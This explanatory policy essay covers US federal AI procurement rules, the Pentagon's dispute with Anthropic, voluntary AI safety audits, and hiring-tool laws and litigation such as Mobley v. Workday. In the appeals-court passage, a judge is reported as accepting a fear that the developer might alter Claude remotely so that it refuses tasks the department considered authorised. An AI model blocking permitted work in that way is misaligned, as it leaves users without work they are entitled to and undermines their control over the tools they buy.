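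On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant "supply chain risk" to his department's systems. On 6 March, the day GSA published its draft clause, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

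The timing and wording suggest that the dispute influenced the draft. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* introduces the draft as following the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic, and the "any lawful" wording is nearly the same in the dispute and the draft. But OMB had given agencies until 11 March to update their purchasing policies for the "unbiased AI" principles, so GSA would have needed new terms anyway.

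The decision also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so an engineering firm that used it to check designs for a military vehicle would have had to find a replacement. By contrast, an ordinary buyer that dislikes a vendor's terms can only stop its own purchases.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation and the president's order in March. In August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

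The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, which was based on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchases. On 25 September it upheld the department's decision by two to one. Anthropic had argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised.

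This reasoning could apply to many suppliers, because almost any developer that hosts a model can change the model's behaviour remotely, whereas an arms manufacturer cannot do that to a rifle it has delivered. The passage concerns what Anthropic might do in future. If a reasonable fear is enough, a developer that states its limits may look riskier to the government than one that keeps quiet. A buyer could address the same fear less drastically by fixing the model version in the contract and testing each update, as a bank would.

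Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was considering all options, including further review. No later ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the department still appeared free to exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. The San Francisco ruling against the other designation did not change this, because the department needs only one valid legal basis. The 180-day period for removing Claude had ended at the start of September.

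### A small seller between two large organisations

Most companies that sell AI to the government do not make their own models. Suppose a company with 15 employees sells an agency a tool that helps staff find the right regulation. The tool uses a large developer's model, which the company buys under a standard online agreement. Under the June revision, it would have owed the government several things that only the developer could supply:

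- a statement, within 30 days of winning the contract, of whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws or policies
- 30 days' notice before any planned material change to the model
- on request, documents about the model's known biases and how its developer tests for them
- an assurance that the model's development and monitoring followed the "unbiased AI" principles

The company could show that it had been diligent either by passing the relevant duties on to the developer through a flow-down clause or by getting an attestation from someone with authority at the developer.

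Neither is practical, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The coalition, which represents government contractors, says that customers can't negotiate major developers' standard terms and that these developers don't write attestations for individual contracts. The company in the example may not learn that the model has changed until the developer publishes its release notes.

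It also can't safely sign without checking. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim to the federal government can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, and reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. A private customer that catches a wrong answer on a questionnaire rarely has a remedy this strong. The threat of liability should discourage careless attestations, but a small company still won't have access to facts that the developer keeps secret.

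Under the bias rules, a contracting officer who terminates a contract because the contractor has not fixed a bias problem can charge the contractor for removing the system, up to a percentage that the officer fills in. If the cap were 20%, a contractor with a $500,000 contract could owe $100,000 because of how another firm trained its model. The June text set no minimum time for fixing the problem.

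ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, objects in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that contractors would not see the test methods until the government was already moving to end their contract. ACT accepts that the government must keep the exact questions secret, since developers could otherwise train a model to pass them. It proposes a general description of the tests, fixed when the parties sign the contract. This is a fair solution, since contractors would know in advance what the tests cover without seeing the questions.

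ACT also found a gap in the June draft's exemption for "common commercial products." The exemption might cover ChatGPT because so many people use it, while a specialist medical model from a small firm would have to meet every requirement, even though it could easily be the safer choice for a medical agency.

Other companies may not realise that the rules apply to them. The law firm Jones Walker gives the example of a contractor that sells sensors or professional services and uses an outside language model to prepare its work. If government data passes through the model, the clause may apply even though the agency did not intend to buy AI. The review would then also cover a kind of AI use that caused problems in Deloitte's report for the Australian government.

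Flow-down clauses are especially hard to apply to open-source models, because a developer may publish a model for anyone to download and have no contract with its users. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called flow-down duties for these developers unworkable.

All these groups represent companies that would benefit from lighter rules. But their main complaint is credible, because many vendors that filled in the cities' AI FactSheets had the same problem, and they had no such rules to oppose.

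The coalition suggests letting contractors rely on published documents such as SOC 2 reports. This would reduce paperwork, but the documents would not show whether a model is truthful or neutral. The coalition's other suggestion is much better. GSA could negotiate terms directly with the main model developers and publish a list of the developers it has accepted. GSA has far more bargaining power than a company with 15 employees, and each developer would have to answer the questions only once. The small company would still be responsible for its own instructions, data and tests. However, a new developer might wait a long time to get on the list, which would favour the largest firms.

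### The White House Accord

The administration has taken a gentler approach to the developers' own safety reviews. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

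The accord initially had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to some in December after meeting the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

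The government is thus asking for internal review without a law requiring it, which has some advantages. The companies agreed to the first deadlines about two months after signing, while Congress might have taken years. Voluntary terms are easier to change when the technology does, and FinCo's year-long AI policy shows how quickly detailed rules can go out of date. Breaking a public promise to the president would also embarrass the companies.

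However, a company can keep these promises without learning much about its models. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, ask it to check whether the new safety team has a written procedure, and meet the commitment as listed. A more useful auditor would test the models, or at least check the company's own tests, and be free to report bad results to the board.

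The auditors will also have far less legal backing than the assessor who checks Meta's privacy programme under its FTC settlement. The accord's published deadlines do not make any launch depend on an auditor's opinion, so a company could release a new model before the audit is finished.

The accord also covers only six companies. Microsoft, whose own review of sensitive uses is among the best documented, did not sign. Nor does the accord cover the thousands of smaller companies that build products on these developers' models, though they could benefit if the audits produced evidence they could pass on to their customers. For example, the company in the earlier example could attach an audited description of how a model handles political questions to its federal contract, instead of a guess.

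The White House is considering whether to turn the commitments into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Some states already have laws, including New York, whose RAISE Act covers the safety of advanced AI. New York's attorney general announced a unit in November to lead enforcement, Crowell & Moring reports. Until a similar federal law exists, the government's main sanction under the accord is publicity. The FTC might be able to treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, but it would probably have to show that the promise mattered to consumers.

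The companies could easily make the accord much more informative. Each could disclose who its auditor is, what the auditor may examine and whether the auditor can delay a release. GSA could then ask for the audit results when it buys a model, which would connect the voluntary audits to contracts that the government can enforce.

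## Hiring tools under the law and under a buyer's questions

A job applicant has no contract with the company whose software ranks them, and often does not know that software was used. The employer can question the vendor and negotiate terms before it buys, as a bank or a federal agency would. The applicant has to rely on the law, or on the employer asking questions that happen to protect applicants too.

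Suppose an employer with offices in New York, Denver and Dublin buys software that scores every application from 0 to 100. A thousand people apply for a job, and a recruiter reads only the 50 applications with the highest scores. New York City, Colorado and the European Union all have laws that cover tools like this, but so far only New York City's main duties are in effect.

### Three laws for one product

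| | EU AI Act | New York City Local Law 144 | Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of hiring AI used in the EU, wherever they are based | Employers and employment agencies that use a scoring tool for jobs in the city | Developers and deployers doing business in Colorado |
| Main duties apply from | 2 December 2027 | 5 July 2023 | 1 January 2027 |
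| Who enforces | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office if one company made both the tool and its underlying model | The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | The state attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, with each day of use counted separately | $20,000 per violation |

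The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The developer must manage the tool's risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documents and instructions, and build in logging and a way for people to supervise it. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the tool, and monitor it in use. A private employer normally does not have to write the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which mainly applies to public bodies, providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit or life and health insurance.

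Under the Act, developers of hiring tools assess their own compliance without an outside certifier, much as they do when answering a vendor questionnaire. But a regulator can demand the technical documents behind a developer's declaration and fine the developer if it has broken the rules.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months. The main reason was that the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cooley adds that a type of system already on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor could release a ranking tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties until the tool's next major redesign. An employer in Dublin should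 ask the vendor when its version of a tool first went on sale.

Colorado's law is much narrower than the 2024 act it replaced. Legislators dropped requirements including risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. A federal court had blocked enforcement of the older act in April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May. At the time, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

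The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the law's first year, on the assumption that it will need 0.4 of an extra employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must also offer a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if the violation can be fixed and was neither knowing nor repeated.

### The laws beside the questionnaire

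The last column of this table combines the standard questionnaires that corporate buyers use, so a particular employer may ask for more or less.

| | EU AI Act | New York City | Colorado | Typical buyer's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias testing | Developer checks data for bias and acts to prevent it | Independent audit by sex, race and ethnicity every year, with a public summary | None required | Do you test for bias? |
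| Notice to applicants | Employer tells applicants it uses the tool | At least 10 business days before use | Before use; a prominent public notice is enough | Rarely asked |
| Human oversight | Developer designs for it; employer assigns competent people | None required | Human review of a rejection on request, if commercially reasonable | Can staff override the tool or switch it off? |
| Logs | Automatic, kept for at least six months | None required | Records that show compliance, kept for three years | Do you record who uses the system? |
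| Data retention | Mostly left to privacy law | Employer discloses its policy | No limit on keeping applicants' data | How long do you keep our data, and do you delete it when we leave? |
| Security | Protection suited to the risks | None required | None required | Dozens or hundreds of questions |
| Accuracy | Suitable for the purpose and stated in the instructions | None required | Developer discloses known limitations | Do you test the model? |
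| Explanation | On request, the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision | The qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses | The AI's role, within 30 days of a rejection | Can you explain the scores to us? |
| Right to complain | To a national authority | To the city | To the attorney general | Not asked |
| Change notices | New assessment after a substantial modification | None required | Developer tells employers about material updates | Do you tell customers about major changes? |

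The EU AI Act is the broadest of the three laws. New York City's law is much narrower, but it is the only one that makes employers publish figures on bias. Colorado's law will give rejected applicants the right to an explanation of the tool's role, but it doesn't require anyone to test the tool for bias.

None of the laws sets a maximum level of bias. A New York employer could publish a poor audit result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although the result might help an applicant sue under ordinary discrimination law.

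Testing a tool for racial bias also requires data about applicants' race, which EU privacy law protects strictly. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for using this data to detect bias, but Cooley notes that the use must still be strictly necessary.

Honouring Colorado's right to human review may take a lot of staff time. If 100 of the 950 applicants ask for a review and each takes 15 minutes, the recruiter needs 25 hours. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply default to the software's output. The law limits the right to reviews that are "commercially reasonable", and an employer could argue that reviews on this scale are not.

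### How the New York law worked

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) uses a measure called the impact ratio. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

An employer can get its audit from the vendor, and the city's rules allow several employers to share one if each contributes its own data or has not yet used the tool. Sharing saves small employers money but can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer's tool passes 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, and a smaller employer's passes 100 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.5 at the smaller employer but 0.9 in the combined data.

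The law also leaves out age and disability, so an employer could publish an audit with excellent results for a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 50.

The best-known study of the law is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues. They had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about the tool. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, a problem they called "null compliance", because an employer that does not use a covered tool has nothing to post, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool is covered.

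Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints about AI hiring tools in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

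In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office said that the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Applicants cannot report those employers either, because they do not know that software screened them. A city inspector could avoid this problem by asking the largest vendors to list their customers in New York, though the city might need stronger legal power to compel an answer.

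Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has committed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it would not show whether the audits have made any tool fairer. That matters more, and neither Wright and colleagues nor the comptroller measured it.

### When a recruiter has the final say

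Employers and vendors often reassure critics that a person makes the hiring decision. In the example, this is true for only 50 of the 1,000 applicants, those whose forms the recruiter reads.

The reassurance also has legal value. Under New York City's rules, a tool is covered only if its score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a person's conclusion. California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgment. Zweifel-Keegan explains that those rules count a person as involved if they understand the output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

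An employer is less likely to avoid Colorado's law this way. The law covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Draft rules from October would go further by presuming that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and reached a result consistent with it. The employer could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information.

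The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that a recruiter may agree with an accurate tool for independent reasons, and that the presumption would then penalise the tool's accuracy (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Agreement is indeed weak evidence of influence. But the applicant cannot find out how the recruiter reached the decision, while the employer has the records, so it makes sense to require the employer to produce them.

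### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, a large supplier of human resources systems. All of them rejected him, often within minutes, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*, a 2026 Stanford Law Review essay. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

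The surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, which occurs when a practice harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it, and the employer cannot justify it. To hold a vendor liable, Mobley relies on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. The federal laws on age and disability discrimination have similar provisions. Mobley argues that employers made Workday their agent by giving it part of a job they used to do themselves.

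Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, has made several important rulings:

- **July 2024.** She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let the agent theory proceed, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.
- **May 2025.** She let the age claim go forward as a nationwide group action that may include millions of applicants, Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reported. Workday had disclosed that its software handled about 1.1 billion applications in the period.
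- **July 2025.** She added applicants screened with features from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. Workday had argued that HiredScore was a separate product built on different technology.
- **June 2026.** She let applicants from outside California use that state's discrimination law, because they alleged that Workday ran the screening from its Californian headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a late claim of bias against Asian Americans.

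The June ruling also left in place a claim that the software detects disability indirectly, for instance through gaps in a person's employment. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* pointed out that Workday had argued only that the plaintiff lacked permission to add the claim, so the ruling was not a judgment that the theory is sound.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. A rejection within minutes suggests that no person read the application, but it does not prove that a biased model rejected it. Some employers set knock-out questions, such as whether an applicant has a driving licence, and software can instantly reject anyone who gives a disqualifying answer.

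That distinction is central to the agent theory. Lin reasoned that a spreadsheet vendor would not become an agent if an employer used its product to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet would only carry out the employer's choice. By contrast, Mobley alleges that Workday's software recommends some candidates and rejects others.

The theory also has to explain how an employer can control an agent whose scoring method it cannot see. Chang argues that the right to control is enough. The employer can override a score, switch off a feature, audit the results or end the contract, much as a company can dismiss an outside recruiter without understanding how the recruiter judges people. This argument is persuasive for a tool that rejects applicants by itself, but less clearly so for one that only makes recommendations. In that case, Chang would have the court look at how often recruiters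 depart from the recommendations.

Applicants avoided this question in another case, filed in January 2026 against Eightfold, which ranks candidates for recruiters. They sued under consumer-reporting laws, which let people see and dispute the information that a reporting company supplies about them. An applicant could use these laws to correct a false entry without proving that the software discriminates.

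Workday has also challenged the age claim, arguing in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Lin did not accept the argument, and in March Workday sought permission for an early appeal. If a higher court agreed with Workday, the age claim, which is the largest part of the case, would probably fail, but the race and disability claims could continue.

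Private lawsuits matter more now because the federal government has stepped back from enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, supported Mobley's agent theory in a 2024 court filing. In January 2025 it withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and that April President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang argues that the agent theory survives because it rests on the wording of the statute and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", which the administration cannot change by order.

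### What the case does to contracts and questionnaires

A vendor that may owe damages to applicants has reason to test for bias even if its customers don't ask. Employers also have more reason to ask, since a suit against the vendor does not release them from liability. The Duane Morris lawyers advise employers to find out what data a tool uses, how it ranks people and whether anyone regularly audits the outcomes. They also recommend reviewing the vendor's warranties, the employer's audit rights and any indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses).

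To check a hiring tool for age bias, a buyer can ask the vendor what share of applicants over 40, and what share under 40, the current version passed for similar jobs. This is a better question than "Do you test for bias?", because a vendor can answer "yes" to that after testing only for sex and race. Buyers would not find these figures in the ISO 42001 certificate that Workday obtained in 2025, since the standard sets no acceptable rejection rates.

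The employer could also run its own test by submitting, say, 200 pairs of invented applications through a test account. The applications in each pair would be identical except for dates that reveal the applicant's age. If the older applicant scored lower in 150 pairs and higher in 50, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The test would not reveal every kind of bias, but the employer would need only the test account from the vendor.

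A vendor's sales claims may also count against it. Chang suggests that plaintiffs could cite a promise to cut recruiters' screening time as a sign that recruiters mostly follow the software. A vendor that claims to save customers 80% of the work will find it harder to argue in court that people make all the decisions.

Chang also argues that liability will not cripple the industry, because vendors and employers can divide the cost through indemnities, which Workday already negotiates with its more than 10,000 customers. Colorado's new law limits this solution by voiding any clause that protects a developer or employer from damages for its own discriminatory conduct under state law. The law makes an exception for a developer that supplied the required documents and whose customer used the tool in a way the developer never intended. Companies may still buy insurance.

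This could improve vetting, because a large vendor has more reason to prevent mistakes if it cannot make a small employer pay for them. The employer cannot rely on the vendor's promise instead of checking how its own recruiters use the scores.

### When poor vetting breaks the law

The FTC has treated a failure to question a vendor as part of a violation. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC's December 2023 complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in stores in largely Black and Asian communities. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

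The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not asked its vendor whether anyone had tested the system's accuracy, even though the contract said the vendor did not guarantee accurate results. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system itself or tracked how often it was wrong. The agency considered these failures part of an unfair business practice. It also said that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order on data security, partly because it had vetted many suppliers only orally and kept no supporting documents.

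The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. Before using a similar system for other purposes, it would have to assess the risks and test the system. It would then have to repeat the tests at least once a year and stop using the system if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had piloted the technology in a limited number of stores and ended the pilot years earlier.

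A settlement does not bind other companies, but their lawyers can use it as a guide to what the FTC considers reasonable. It gives employers a practical reason to ask about accuracy and keep the answers. Employers may come to value the record more than the answers, as Lauren Edelman found with earlier anti-discrimination procedures. But the FTC's complaint concerned wrongful searches and missing tests as well as missing paperwork, so a completed questionnaire alone would not have been an adequate defence.

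California has taken a similar approach to hiring. Under state regulations in force since October 2025, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant when an applicant sues, as are the quality of the tests, how recent they are and what the employer did about the results. An employer that ignores a bad test result may therefore be in a worse legal position than its testing records suggest.

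### Legal duties as terms of sale

Some laws give buyers new questions to ask. Under Colorado's October draft, an employer would have to tell a rejected applicant the names of the sources of the personal data it used, including data brokers, schools and former employers. The draft also presumes that the employer knows which sources its vendor used. Crenshaw calls this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and wants employers to name only categories of source. But a category such as "public records" would not help an applicant find and correct a false court record. If the rule survives, buyers will probably routinely ask hiring vendors to name every source of their data.

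Colorado's law also entitles employers to some answers without negotiation. Developers must describe a tool's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data, explain how to monitor it, and give notice of material updates. A firm with 15 employees would get the same basic information as a bank. The developer may withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the employer if it withholds information the employer needs for its notices to applicants.

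In Europe, public buyers can turn the AI Act's duties into contract terms. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission has written voluntary model clauses, which it updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

The full version follows the Act closely. It requires the supplier to manage risks, document the data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. The supplier must also help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected. If a city used a ranking tool to hire social workers, it could use its contract to demand the reasons for an applicant's low score and pass them on to the applicant.

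A city that signs such a contract today can also enforce its clauses immediately, whereas the Act's main duties for new hiring tools start in December 2027, and older systems used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The city needs enough bargaining power to get the clauses and enough expertise to notice a breach. An applicant normally cannot enforce them, because the contract is between the city and the supplier.

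### Whom the questions and the laws protect

Applicants rely largely on the law for notice, explanations and a way to complain. A typical procurement questionnaire gives them none of these, and the employer buying the tool has little commercial reason to offer them. It may even prefer that applicants not know why it rejected them, since an explanation can lead to a lawsuit.

A buyer's questions about security can protect applicants' personal details as well as the buyer's reputation. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into McHire, a hiring chatbot that Paradox.ai ran for McDonald's, through an old test account whose password was "123456". They could reach as many as 64 million records of applicants' chats. New York City's and Colorado's hiring laws would not have prevented this, because neither sets security standards. A buyer's questions about passwords and old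 accounts might have, especially if the buyer had also tested the answers.

The laws also protect buyers. Colorado's update notices help employers detect a change in the software before it affects more applicants. The EU AI Act requires developers to state a tool's accuracy in its instructions, information that many vendors would not give American cities voluntarily. Colorado also protects vendors by letting them keep trade secrets and barring applicants from suing under the new law itself.

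Bias testing can protect both applicants and employers, depending on what the employer does with the result. If an employer learns that a tool passes older applicants half as often as younger ones and stops using it, applicants benefit even if the employer acted only to avoid a lawsuit. If the employer files the result and keeps using the tool, the test protects neither. New York City's law was supposed to address this by making the results public, but few of the employers that Wright and colleagues checked had posted any.
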